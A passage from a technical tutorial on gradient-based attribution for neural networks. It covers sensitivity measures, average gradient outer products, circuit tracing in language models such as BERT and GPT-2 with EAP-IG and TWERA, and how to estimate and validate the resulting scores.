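y = 0.2x₁ − 5x₂ + 10x₂ · [x₃ > 0] + noise,

where the bracket is 1 if x₃ is positive and 0 otherwise, and the features vary independently and evenly between −1 and 1. The slope for x₂ is −5 for half the records and +5 for the other half. Its average is zero, but its standard deviation is 5.

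RHALE divides a feature's range into bins and plots the mean and standard deviation of the derivative in each. In an example with 100 records, 20 equal bins held about five records each, and the estimates were far from the true values of 0 and 5. RHALE merges bins where the effects are similar, and in this example it used a single bin. Bins that are too wide also cause error, because the average slope can change within a bin, and the standard deviation then includes this change as well as the differences between records with the same feature value.

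The standard deviation shows that the effect of x₂ varies between records, but not that x₃ determines its sign. To find this out, the user has to compare records with positive slopes to those with negative slopes, or fit a tree like that of Scholbeck and colleagues.

For x₃, the mean and standard deviation are both zero. Gkolemis and colleagues take this to confirm that x₃ isn't related to the output, since they count the last term as part of the effect of x₂. This is debatable, because moving x₃ from just below zero to just above it changes the output by 10x₂, which can be as large as 10. The derivative doesn't capture this jump because it is zero on both sides. Most neural networks are continuous, but their output can still change steeply over a very narrow range. If a sample contains no records in that range, the gradients will miss the effect too.

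Very different distributions of slopes can have the same mean and standard deviation. If half the slopes are 1 and half are −1, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The values are essentially the same if 98% of the slopes are 0, 1% are about 7 and 1% are about −7. A histogram of the slopes would show the difference.

### Averaging squared gradients

Squaring each gradient before averaging makes all the values non-negative, so they can't cancel. Engineers call this average a derivative-based global sensitivity measure. It combines the mean and the spread:

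νᵢ = E[(∂f/∂xᵢ)²] = (E[∂f/∂xᵢ])² + Var(∂f/∂xᵢ).

In the running example, x₁ scores 0² + 1 = 1 and x₂ scores 2² + 1 = 5. The score for x₁ now shows that the model uses the feature, but not whether the feature raises or lowers the output. The score is 1 over class A, over class B and over all the records, even though x₁ raises the output in one class and lowers it in the other.

Squaring also gives extra weight to large gradients. A feature with a slope of 1 everywhere has the same score as one with a slope of 10 in 1% of records and 0 elsewhere. If the network estimates some true relationship, errors in its gradients can also add to the score. Random errors tend to cancel in a signed average, but their squares accumulate, so an irrelevant feature almost never scores exactly zero.

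Horel and Giesecke (2019), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, developed a test of whether a feature's mean squared gradient is larger than chance alone would produce. They square the gradient partly so that positive and negative values don't cancel out. The user chooses how to weight the inputs, as with a distribution of interest. The test doesn't require retraining the network without the feature, but their theory covers only networks with a single hidden layer.

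Squared gradients also help to bound a feature's share of the output's variance. The total Sobol' index Sᵢ is the share of the variance that involves feature i, either alone or in combination with other features. Estimating it directly usually takes many runs of the model. For independent Gaussian features, Kucherenko and Iooss give bounds that become, once each feature has mean zero,

σᵢ² · (E[∂f/∂xᵢ])² / V ≤ Sᵢ ≤ σᵢ² · E[(∂f/∂xᵢ)²] / V,

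where σᵢ² is the variance of the feature and V is the variance of the output. Subtracting a feature's mean doesn't affect its gradient, so the user can always meet this condition. The Gaussian version of the running example has V = 5.

| Feature | Average gradient | Mean squared gradient | Lower bound | Total index | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| x₂ | 2 | 5 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

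A feature with a large average gradient must matter, but one with a small average gradient may or may not matter. If the mean squared gradient is small, the feature must contribute little to the variance, so the user can safely ignore it.

The upper bound can be far too high. For a test function with eight inputs, Kucherenko and Iooss calculated a bound of 3.83 for the most important input, although its true index was 0.79 and no index can exceed 1. The bounds still ranked all the inputs correctly. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) adds that some heavy-tailed distributions have no such bound, and studies weighted versions of the measure.

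Rankings can also go wrong. Let

f = 0.5x₁ + 0.01 · sin(100x₂),

where both features are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The mean squared gradients are 0.25 and 0.5, so x₂ ranks first, although it never changes the output by more than 0.01 from its central value. The average gradient is (0.5, 0) and ranks x₁ first. Here cancellation is useful because it removes a ripple that makes almost no difference to the output.

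### Averaging gradient outer products

The mean squared gradient scores one feature at a time. To see how features act together, the user can average the products of every pair of partial derivatives, which gives the matrix

C = E[∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ].

Its diagonal holds the mean squared gradients. Each off-diagonal entry is positive if its two features tend to push the output in the same direction and negative if they tend to push it in opposite directions. The running example gives these matrices.

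| Distribution of interest | First row of C | Second row of C |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | (1, 2) | (2, 5) |
| Class B | (1, −2) | (−2, 5) |
| All four records | (1, 0) | (0, 5) |

The off-diagonal entry is positive for class A, where both derivatives are positive, and negative for class B, where they have opposite signs. These entries cancel over the whole population, so the matrix prevents cancellation only on its diagonal.

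*Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* (Constantine and Diaz, 2015) uses the eigenvectors of C to find the directions in which the output varies most. Each eigenvalue is the mean squared slope along its eigenvector. If only a few eigenvalues are large, the model depends mostly on a few combinations of features, and these directions span its active subspace. Two features whose entries in an eigenvector have opposite signs have opposite effects on the output along that direction. The eigenvector's overall sign is arbitrary, so the signs don't show which feature raises the output.

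One paper compared several measures on a formula for the time a piston takes to complete one cycle. The table shows the four most important of its seven inputs, each rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Input | Total Sobol' index | Mean squared gradient | Regression coefficient | First eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface area | 0.599 | 0.0449 | −0.735 | −0.794 |
| Initial gas volume | 0.353 | 0.0265 | 0.557 | 0.577 |
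| Spring coefficient | 0.067 | 0.0040 | −0.142 | −0.104 |
| Piston weight | 0.051 | 0.0032 | 0.196 | 0.160 |

All four measures agree on the first two inputs. The spring coefficient ranks above the piston weight on the two measures without signs and below it on the two with signs, probably because the spring's effect varies more across the inputs, so part of it cancels in a linear fit. Only the regression coefficients and the first eigenvector can show that a larger surface area and a larger gas volume have opposite effects on the cycle time.

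The first eigenvector is misleading if several eigenvalues are equal. For f = (x₁² + x₂²)/2, with both inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1, the two features are equally important and both eigenvalues of C are 1/3. Keeping only one eigenvector can give the second feature a score of zero. Constantine and Diaz therefore recommend looking for a large gap between eigenvalues before deciding how many eigenvectors to keep.

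Comparing the directions for parts of the population with those for the whole population can show where the overall result does not hold. *Overcoming global sensitivity limitations* (2025) makes this comparison for the parameters of scientific models. In the running example, the main direction for class A is about 22 degrees from the main direction for all the records.

### Gradient outer products in neural networks

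Machine learning researchers call C the average gradient outer product. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) multiplies the input features by this matrix during learning, which amplifies the features with large gradients. According to a hypothesis called the Neural Feature Ansatz, trained networks do something similar, in that for a layer with weights W, the matrix WᵀW closely tracks the average gradient outer product with respect to that layer's inputs. If this were always true, the weights alone would show which inputs to a layer matter across the training data.

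*On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites a proof that WᵀW matches the square root of C in two-layer linear networks under particular training conditions. But the relationship doesn't hold in general. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) constructs a counterexample in which almost all the probability is on one input, so that input's gradient dominates C. The resulting matrix is nearly uncorrelated with WᵀW. A user who wants the population measure should therefore compute it from the gradients instead of inferring it from the weights.

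In *AGOP as Explanation*, Katakam (2026) used the diagonal of C as a single saliency map for a whole dataset. The first three tests in the table used 8 × 8 pixel images, each with a small shape that determined the class. The last used realistic scenes of metal and rubber objects. The scores measure the overlap between the highlighted pixels and the correct ones, so higher is better.

| Test | Mean squared gradient | Integrated Gradients | Random map |
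|---|---|---|---|
| Shape added to background | 0.235 | 0.218 | 0.059 |
| Shape multiplied by background | 0.337 | 0.048 | 0.060 |
| Shape moved and rotated | 0.080 | 0.540 | 0.061 |
| Realistic scenes | 0.149 | 0.109 | 0.130 |

The population map did well when the relevant pixels stayed in the same place. In the second test, the gradient at a relevant pixel depended on the random background, which made individual maps unreliable. Squaring the gradients and averaging them across images still brought out the pixels that mattered. When the shape moved, the population map was barely better than a random one, even with squaring.

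The realistic scenes are weak evidence for the earlier results, though Katakam presents them as confirmation. A random map also beat Integrated Gradients on these scenes, and the best result, from SmoothGrad, was 0.179.

In a fifth test, the class depended on whether exactly one of two conditions held, so a pixel's effect changed sign depending on whether the other condition held. The average gradient was close to zero. The highest-scoring pixel of the squared map fell inside the shape in 50% of images, compared with 20% for Integrated Gradients and 5% for a random map. No method highlighted the whole shape well.

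Averaging over more inputs doesn't help if the network has learned to depend on the wrong directions. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) analyses a fitted model where almost none of C's total lies on the directions that determine the true outcome, even when C is averaged exactly over the whole population. C still describes the model correctly, because the model depends mostly on irrelevant directions.

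Gradients with respect to the inputs also cannot show how a network represents what it has learned. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) constructs networks that compute the same function with different hidden units and have the same matrix C. To distinguish them, the user has to cut the network at a hidden layer and take the gradients there.

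## Choosing between one prompt, a task and a corpus in language models

A researcher who wants to know how a language model chooses "are" over "is" can compute gradients for one sentence, or average them over a set of sentences written to test verb agreement or a large sample of ordinary text. For an image classifier, the corresponding choices are a single image, the images in one class, and the whole population of images. Researchers who study language models mostly look for circuits, so the distribution of interest also affects which parts of the model they consider responsible for a behaviour.

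### Influence patterns in BERT

BERT is an early language model that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. In "the farmers that the guard likes ___ happy", it should prefer "are" to "is", even though the nearest noun, "guard", is singular. Lu and colleagues wanted to trace the route by which each word affects this choice. Their quantity of interest was the score of the correct verb minus the score of the wrong one.

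Each layer of BERT holds one vector for every word position. Information reaches the next layer through attention heads, which move it between positions, or through a skip connection, which copies a position's vector forward. A path is one complete chain of such steps from an input word to the output. A pattern fixes some of the nodes along the way and includes every path that passes through them. If the pattern's nodes are π₀, π₁, …, πₖ, its influence is

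I(π) = E[(∂π₁/∂π₀) · (∂π₂/∂π₁) · … · (∂πₖ/∂πₖ₋₁)].

Each derivative already sums over all the paths between two neighbouring nodes in the pattern, so there is no need to list them. A ten-word sentence has at least a million paths through BERT's layers, and at least 10¹¹ if attention heads count as separate nodes.

In the running example, x₁ affects the output through the hidden units z₁ and z₂. It raises both at a rate of 1, so its influence through each unit equals that unit's influence, and the two add up to the total influence of x₁.

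The derivatives have to be multiplied before averaging. Let f = x⁴, with the hidden unit z = x², and let P be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. The derivative of f with respect to z averages ⅔, and the derivative of z with respect to x averages 1. Multiplying these averages gives ⅔, but the average of the product is 1, which is the correct influence of x.

Lu and colleagues averaged influence along a separate line for each sentence. The line runs from a baseline, built from the embedding of BERT's [MASK] token (its placeholder for a hidden word), to the real sentence. For a pattern with one hidden unit between input and output, multiplying the pattern's influence by the change in the input would give conductance.

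The search for a strong pattern starts with only the word and the output, then adds one node per layer, each time choosing the node that keeps the most influence. This search can miss the strongest pattern. The patterns it found accounted for 22% to 33% of the positive influence on the grammar tests, but only 7% on a sentiment task.

### Consistency across a thousand sentences

The grammar tests had six subtasks, four on verb agreement and two on pronouns such as "himself". Lu and colleagues sampled 1,000 sentences for each subtask, all with a fixed structure. They checked whether the same nodes kept appearing in the patterns, rather than averaging the influences over the sentences.

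If a node appears in a share p of the patterns, its entropy is

H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p).

A node's entropy is 0 if the node appears in every pattern or in none, and 1 if it appears in half of them. The pattern entropy is the average over all nodes. Subtasks with lower pattern entropy, and so more consistent patterns, had a larger average score difference in favour of the correct word. Patterns built from attention weights did not show this relation.

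Six subtasks are a small sample, and the search itself may produce part of the relation. When a word has little influence, many nodes are nearly tied, so the search may pick a different one in each sentence. The full stop, for example, had low influence and high entropy. The nouns between subject and verb were an exception, with both high influence and high entropy.

Averaging over the whole task would also hide differences between individual sentence patterns. Influence from the word "that" followed the same route as influence from the subject when the subject was singular, as if BERT were treating "that" as a singular pronoun, but took a different route when the subject was plural. In one set of sentences with singular subjects, accuracy was 99% with the verb "hate", 100% with "love" and only 82% with "like".

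Lu and colleagues then set every node outside the positive patterns to zero, and BERT still got 96% to 100% of the verb-agreement sentences right. When they instead kept the node with the highest internal influence in each layer, it got 50% to 71% right. However, they found the patterns by looking for influence in favour of the right word, so the search used the correct answer. On the two pronoun subtasks, the reduced model did better than the full one, scoring 98% and 99% compared with the full model's 83% and 73%. The test is therefore good evidence that the patterns contain enough information for the right answer, but weaker evidence that BERT normally relies on them alone.

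### Scoring components over a task

Most circuit research scores components over a set of prompts, often starting from activation patching. This method pairs a prompt with a corrupted version that has a different correct answer. For "The parents", which should be followed by "are", the corrupted prompt could be "The parent", which should be followed by "is". The researcher replaces one component's activation with its value from the other prompt and measures the change in the output. Each component requires a separate run.

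Attribution patching estimates all these changes at once by multiplying each component's change in activation by a gradient. Edge attribution patching (EAP) does the same for the connections between components. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes EAP as a first-order approximation, which can be poor if the output is locally flat, because the gradient is then zero. To address this, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced EAP-IG, which averages the gradient along the line from the corrupted prompt to the original one, as the IG-inputs score does for hidden units.

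To get a score for the whole task, the researcher averages over prompt pairs:

score(v) = E[(v(x) − v(x′)) · G(x, x′)],

where x is the original prompt, x′ is its corrupted version, v is the component's activation, and G is the average gradient for that pair. Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs for each verb-agreement task, although they averaged along a line of activations instead of inputs. The distribution of interest here is a mixture with one line for each pair.

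Whether effects cancel depends on the quantity of interest as well as on the prompts. Suppose a unit has activation 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, and the score of "are" minus the score of "is" equals this activation. Half the prompts have plural subjects, and each corrupted prompt switches the subject between singular and plural.

| Quantity of interest | Average influence | Average attribution |
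|---|---|---|
| "are" minus "is" | 1 | 0 |
| Correct verb minus wrong verb | 0 | 2 |

In the first row, the gradient is always 1, but the change in activation is 2 for plural prompts and −2 for singular ones. In the second row, the gradient also changes sign, so the attribution is 2 for every prompt, while the influences average to zero. A researcher who averages attributions over a balanced task should therefore use the correct verb's score minus the wrong verb's.

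The corrupted prompts serve as the reference distribution and differ from the originals only in the changed word. A component that responds identically to an original prompt and its corrupted version gets a score of zero. The resulting circuit can explain why the model predicted "are" rather than "is", but not how it predicted that a verb would come next.

Ordinary text doesn't come in such pairs, so Arora and colleagues also scored components against a baseline of zero activation, using only the original prompts. Circuits made of neurons inside the MLP blocks, which process each word position separately, still needed far fewer units than circuits made of the blocks' outputs.

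### What a task average can hide

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for every prompt. To explain why an attention head attends from one word to another, the method splits what earlier components wrote at the two positions into simple signals and uses Integrated Gradients to score each signal's effect on the head's attention. It then removes signals in order of score until the attention falls below a threshold. Repeating this procedure for the heads that sent the signals produces the circuit.

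They applied it to unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", where the correct next word is "Mary". The correct name came first in half the prompts, as in this example, and second in the other half. They also used 15 different wordings. They kept only prompts the model answered correctly, measured how much each pair of circuits overlapped, and grouped similar circuits.

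In GPT-2 Small, the circuits formed two clearly separated groups based on the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they formed many smaller groups based on the wording of the prompts. The same set of prompts can therefore be two tasks for one model and many for another.

One attention head in GPT-2 copies the correct name to the output. It appeared in the circuits for both name orders but received very different signals in each. When the correct name came second, four other heads marked it as the second item in a pair. When it came first, the signals reflected more general cues about parallel structure. An average over the task could correctly rank this head as important without showing that the model identifies the name in two ways. The combined signals into the head for the two orders also pointed in partly opposite directions, so averaging them would partly cancel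 them.

The comparison of signals relies on one representative circuit from each group, and another language model wrote the signals' descriptions. In a wider test, such descriptions passed a statistical check for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The grouping by name order doesn't depend on the descriptions and is better supported.

Similarly, a multilingual model used many of the same components for prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but some of the signals differed by language. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, so Franco and colleagues could separate what the languages share from what is specific to each.

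A circuit found on one prompt may also fail to generalise. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found 257 neurons with high attributions. They selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer. They then tested one neuron from the "say a capital" group on 50 similar questions. In most of them, changing its activation was enough to make the model answer with the state instead of its capital, which is evidence that the neuron's role wasn't peculiar to the Dallas prompt.

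### Weights averaged over a corpus

A researcher could read the model's weights directly to find connections that matter across all kinds of text. The weights don't depend on a prompt, but many of them connect parts of the model that are never active together.

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues study this problem in a replacement for the original model. They train a network called a transcoder to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP blocks using features that are rarely active and often correspond to recognisable concepts. Features affect one another through the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. The direct effect of one feature on another is the source feature's activation times a fixed number called the virtual weight. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had already split attributions between features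 into these two factors.

For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues draw an attribution graph of the active features and the connections between them. Inactive features drop out automatically. Over a whole corpus, millions of features share the residual stream, and two that are never active together can have a large virtual weight between them by accident, which is called interference. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe interference as a central obstacle to moving from single examples to the whole model, and say they study attribution graphs mainly to avoid it.

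One remedy is to average over text how much each source feature contributes while the target feature is active. If aᵢ is the activation of the source, aⱼ the activation of the target, and Vᵢⱼ the virtual weight between them, the expected residual attribution is

ERAᵢⱼ = E[1(aⱼ > 0) · aᵢ] · Vᵢⱼ.

The bracket 1(aⱼ > 0) is 1 if the target is active and 0 otherwise. Weak activations often have no clear meaning, so Ameisen and colleagues prefer a version that gives more weight to text where the target is strongly active. They call it target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

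TWERAᵢⱼ = (E[aᵢ · aⱼ] / E[aⱼ]) · Vᵢⱼ.

The fraction is the source's average activation over a corpus, with each position weighted by the target's activation. Each target feature therefore has its own distribution of interest.

Suppose a corpus has 100 word positions, and a target feature has activation 1 at ten of them and 0 elsewhere. Three sources feed into the target feature.

| Source | Activity | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
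|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 at five of the target's positions | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 at 20 other positions | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 20 at all ten of the target's positions | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 |

Source B has by far the largest virtual weight, but both averages correctly give it zero because it is never active with the target. Adding 900 positions of unrelated text would divide every ERA score by ten but leave the TWERA scores unchanged, so a target's rarity doesn't lower its TWERA scores.

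Both scores are attributions, and multiplying by the source's activation removes the interference. The influence of source B on the target, averaged over the same corpus, would be its virtual weight times the share of positions where the target is active, or 0.3, so a plain average gradient would still rank B first.

### Limits of corpus-wide weights

Ameisen and colleagues compared rankings by raw virtual weight and by TWERA for a feature that prompts the model to name a game. Many of the strongest connections by raw virtual weight were to unrelated concepts. TWERA removed many of these and kept sensible ones, such as one to a feature for the sport of ultimate frisbee. This is a single illustrative example and does not measure how often TWERA succeeds.

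TWERA also gave high scores to many connections with tiny virtual weights, like source C. Its ranking therefore depends heavily on which features occur together, and *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that this makes it dependent on the dataset. But small weights can still matter. A follow-up in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability articles, found helpful and harmful weights across the whole range of sizes in a trained model. It measured helpfulness by removing one weight at a time and recording the effect on the model's loss, which is a more direct check than the size of either score.

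TWERA can also give a very effective inhibitory connection a score close to zero, because a source that strongly suppresses its target is rarely active at the same time as the target. Neither average includes effects that pass through attention heads.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) kept only the weights each method ranked highest in a toy model of interference and measured the loss. A method that learns which weights to keep did better than virtual weights, TWERA and Expected Gradients, and reached a lower loss than the full model. But it learns its ranking for a target metric, so a test of that metric probably favours it.

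Using a narrower distribution to select features can avoid interference without changing the weights or averaging over general text. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features active on at least ten of them. Most of the raw virtual weights between these features made sense. Some features detected the numbers, others combined them, such as a last digit of 6 with a last digit of 9, and these fed into features for the sum.

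### Signs that the level is wrong

A single prompt is the natural choice for investigating a particular error. It also allows a replacement model to match the original more closely. The largest transcoder for Ameisen and colleagues' smaller model reproduced that model's most likely next word on only half of the test prompts. For a single prompt, they could add correction terms that made the outputs match exactly, although the replacement might still compute them differently. If rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changes the circuit, the result is too narrow to support a claim about the task.

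A task average suits questions about an ability, such as verb agreement, if most of the task's prompts use the same parts of the model and other tasks use different ones. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested both conditions on six tasks and five language models, with 1,000 prompts per task. They defined each prompt's circuit as the 10% of units with the highest scores, and the task's circuit as the units that appeared in at least half of the prompt circuits. They measured how much of each prompt's circuit belonged to the task's circuit. They also set the task's circuit to zero and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing other tasks' circuits. These are the results with EAP-IG.

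| Units in the circuit | Median share reused across prompts | Extra damage to the circuit's own task |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

The heads and blocks were consistent, but removing one task's circuit hurt other tasks almost as much. The model probably needs such parts for many kinds of text, so a researcher should compare their scores with those from a broader corpus before calling them a circuit for the task. By contrast, the neurons that recurred were usually important to their own task but made up very little of what the model used on any one prompt. In that case, grouping the prompts by their circuits, as Franco and colleagues did, may reveal several smaller tasks.

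The choice of method can matter as much as the choice of prompts. For heads and blocks, the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, where 1 means identical. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23. Some differences between circuits also come from the sample of prompts.

Corpus-wide weights are most useful for learning what a feature usually connects to, including in contexts the researcher didn't think to test. If the ranking of connections changes substantially between news articles and computer code, the corpus mixes uses that need separate averages. A behaviour that is rare in the corpus may not show up in the weights at all, even if it is the reason for the investigation.

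## Estimating, checking and reporting the result

Users rarely have every input that a distribution of interest covers, so in practice they estimate the influence from a sample, which introduces sampling error. Averaging along a line adds a second error because the software evaluates the gradient at only a few points. Both errors are easy to measure, but it takes more work to check whether an accurate average supports the claim someone wants to make with it.

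### Sampling error

The basic estimate takes four steps.

1. Draw n inputs at random from P.
2. Run the network on each input, compute the quantity of interest, and run a backward pass to get its gradient with respect to the chosen features or hidden units.
3. Average the n gradients for each feature.
4. Divide the standard deviation s of each feature's gradients by √n. The result is the standard error of the average.

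A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side of the average. To get a margin of m, the user therefore needs

n = (1.96 · s / m)²

inputs. If the gradients have a standard deviation of 1, a margin of 0.1 takes 385 inputs, and a margin of 0.05 takes 1,537.

In the running example, f = x₁·x₂, both derivatives have a standard deviation of 1 over the four records. If these records are the whole distribution, the average over them is exact. If they stand for a large population, the user would need 385 draws for a margin of 0.1. Sampling each class separately can reduce this number. The derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 throughout class A and −1 throughout class B, so one record from each class is enough to calculate the derivative's exact average.

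The standard error formula assumes independent inputs. Ten scans from each of 40 patients provide less information than one scan from each of 400 patients. A simple solution is to average the influence over each patient's scans and treat the 40 averages as the sample. The same applies when P gives each input its own line or Gaussian, so the standard error should come from the averages for each input, not from all the individual points.

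Rare, large gradients can make the standard error misleading. Suppose a gradient is 100 at 1% of inputs and 0 elsewhere, so its average is 1. A sample of 100 inputs has a 37% chance of containing none of the large gradients, in which case the estimate and its standard error are both zero. Reducing the margin of error to 0.1 would take about 38,000 inputs.

If each of the 4,096 units in VGG16's first fully connected layer gets a 95% interval, about 205 of the intervals will miss the true value even if every calculation is correct. Units at the top of a ranking are there partly because errors raised their estimated scores, so those scores tend to be too high. Re-estimating the selected units' scores on new inputs removes this bias.

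### Integration error along a line

The saturating function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) shows the error from using too few points. Its exact attribution at x = 2, with a baseline of 0, is 1. A right-endpoint sum divides the line into equal steps, takes the gradient at the end of each step, and multiplies the average by 2. The results below take the slope of a ReLU at zero to be 0, as most software does.

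| Steps | Points with gradient 1 | Estimated attribution | Gap from completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 24 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 49 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The last column shows the error as the change in output minus the sum of the attributions. Comparing step counts might miss this error, because the estimate is 0.8 with both 5 and 10 steps. The estimate also depends on where in each step the gradient is taken. With 50 steps, taking it at the midpoint gives exactly 1.

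A gap of zero doesn't prove that the individual attributions are correct. If the model subtracts this function of x₂ from the same function of x₁, the output at (2, 2) is 0. Five steps give attributions of 0.8 and −0.8 instead of 1 and −1, and the errors cancel in the sum.

For circuits in language models, a few steps can be enough. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* compared EAP-IG, which averages gradients at steps between a corrupted prompt and the original, with a simpler method that averages only the gradients at the two prompts. With five steps, EAP-IG did better than the simpler method on only one of six tasks, verb agreement. With two steps it did worse, although both methods then average two gradients.

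### What the software computes

TruLens represents a distribution of interest as a list of points with equal probability. Its linear distribution spaces them evenly between a baseline and the input, and its Gaussian distribution draws them around the input. The Gaussian setting is a variance, so a standard deviation of 0.15 is entered as 0.0225.

Each distribution also sets the multiplier that converts influence into attribution. The multiplier is the feature's value by default, but for the linear distribution it is the feature's value minus the baseline. These are the scores for the input (3, 1) in the running example, with a baseline of (0, 0) and enough points.

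| Distribution | Multiplier off | Multiplier on |
|---|---|---|
| Point | (1, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Linear | (0.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Gaussian | (1, 3) | (3, 3) |

The TruLens class for input features uses the point distribution with the multiplier on, so its default result is gradient times input. Its default quantity of interest is the highest class score. In an average over all cat images, misclassified images will therefore contribute gradients of other classes' scores unless the user selects the "cat" score. The built-in distributions all start from a single input, so the user has to average over the class separately.

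Captum's "internal influence" method covers only one distribution, which lies along the straight line from a baseline input to the given input. Captum describes the method as approximating the integral of a layer's gradients along this line, with a baseline of zero if the user doesn't supply one. The line runs through input space, not the layer's activation space, and the description doesn't include multiplying by the change in activation. The result is therefore influence over a line, not conductance or a class average. If the user sets the baseline equal to the input, the method gives the plain gradient at that input, which the user can then average over any set of inputs.

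Captum's *Layer Attribution* page describes a method that uses 50 steps by default and returns the gap from completeness only on request. Its default points and weights come from Gauss–Legendre integration, which is very accurate for smooth functions. ReLU networks have discontinuous gradients, so the gap is still worth checking.

### Checks matched to the distribution

A useful check depends on which inputs the explanation covers.

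| Distribution of interest | Main risk | Check |
|---|---|---|
| One input | The gradient changes a short distance away | Change the feature by a realistic amount and compare the output with the prediction |
| Gaussian neighbourhood | The result depends on the width | Repeat with half and double the width |
| Line from a baseline | Too few steps, or an unsuitable baseline | Measure the completeness gap and try a second baseline |
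| One class or task | Members of the group work differently | Compare individual rankings with the average ranking |
| Whole population | Opposite effects cancel, or common inputs dominate | Report the spread, the signs and the average for each class |

A simple way to compare rankings for a class is to count how many of the top ten units in the class average are also in the top ten for each input. If the overlap is low, the average may not describe any member of the class. If it is high, the user should also compare the ranking with one from other classes, which Leino and colleagues did not do when they compared individual and class rankings on VGG16.

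Repeating the calculation on a second sample shows whether the ranking of units is stable. Two units with influences of 0.50 and 0.51 may swap places even when both estimates are accurate, so a change in order matters less than a large change in score. The share of positive gradients is also worth recording because it can reveal positive and negative gradients cancelling in the average.

The final check is to change the features or units and measure the output on inputs that were not used to compute the ranking. These inputs should come from the same distribution P, since a ranking computed for cats may not hold for dogs. Small, equal increases test influence, and resetting units to a baseline tests attribution. Making the same changes to randomly chosen units provides a comparison.

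Removing features can also produce inputs unlike any the network saw in training, so a fall in the output may reflect the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of important information. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes one remedy, which is to remove the top-ranked features from all the data and train a new network. This avoids the unfamiliar inputs but tests a different network. If x₂ always equals x₁ and the original network uses only x₁, a new network trained without x₁ can use x₂ and lose no accuracy.

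Captum's *attribution algorithms* page lists two ready-made measures, infidelity and sensitivity. Sensitivity measures how much the scores change when the input changes slightly. Infidelity measures how well the scores predict changes in the output:

E[(I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²],

where φ is the list of scores and I is a random change to the input. At (3, 1) in the running example, with Gaussian changes of standard deviation 0.1, the influences (1, 3) have an infidelity of 0.0001. Gradient times input, (3, 3), has an infidelity of 0.0401. This doesn't make it a worse attribution, because the formula multiplies each score by the change in its feature and therefore needs a rate.

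Two further tests can reveal more basic failures. One replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, which should change the scores substantially. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients pass this test, while guided backpropagation, which lets only positive gradients through each ReLU, fails it. The other trains a model to rely on a known shortcut, such as a particular word, so the user can check whether the method ranks that word near the top. In their survey, Sarpong and Commey recommend using several measures because a method that ranks first on one often ranks last on another.

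### Necessity and sufficiency

Two removal tests can disagree because they test different claims. In *Interpreting Interpretations*, Wang, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) distinguish necessity from sufficiency. A necessity test sets features to a baseline value in order of score and measures how quickly the output falls. A sufficiency test starts with the baseline input, restores features in the same order, and measures how quickly the output rises.

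Their example is f = max(x₁, x₂) with a third feature, x₃, that the model ignores. All three features are 1, and the baseline value is 0.

| Order of the features | Output after removing 1, 2 and 3 features | Output after restoring 1, 2 and 3 features |
|---|---|---|
| x₃, x₂, x₁ | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

The necessity test can't distinguish the first two orders, although the first puts the irrelevant feature at the top. Neither x₁ nor x₂ is necessary, because the other keeps the output at 1. But each is sufficient, so the sufficiency test detects the mistake.

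Both tests use only the order of the scores. For f = 2x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), scores of 2 and 1 give the same order as scores of 100 and 1. Wang and colleagues add a proportionality test, which removes features from the top of the ranking and, separately, features with the same total score from the bottom. If the scores are proportional to the features' effects, the output should fall equally in both cases.

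They ran these tests on 9,600 ImageNet photographs with VGG16. DeepLIFT did relatively well on necessity, and GradCAM, which produces a coarse map from a late layer, did relatively well on sufficiency. No method was best at everything. They multiplied the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients scores by the input or its difference from the baseline, so their results concern attributions. They left distributional influence for future work.

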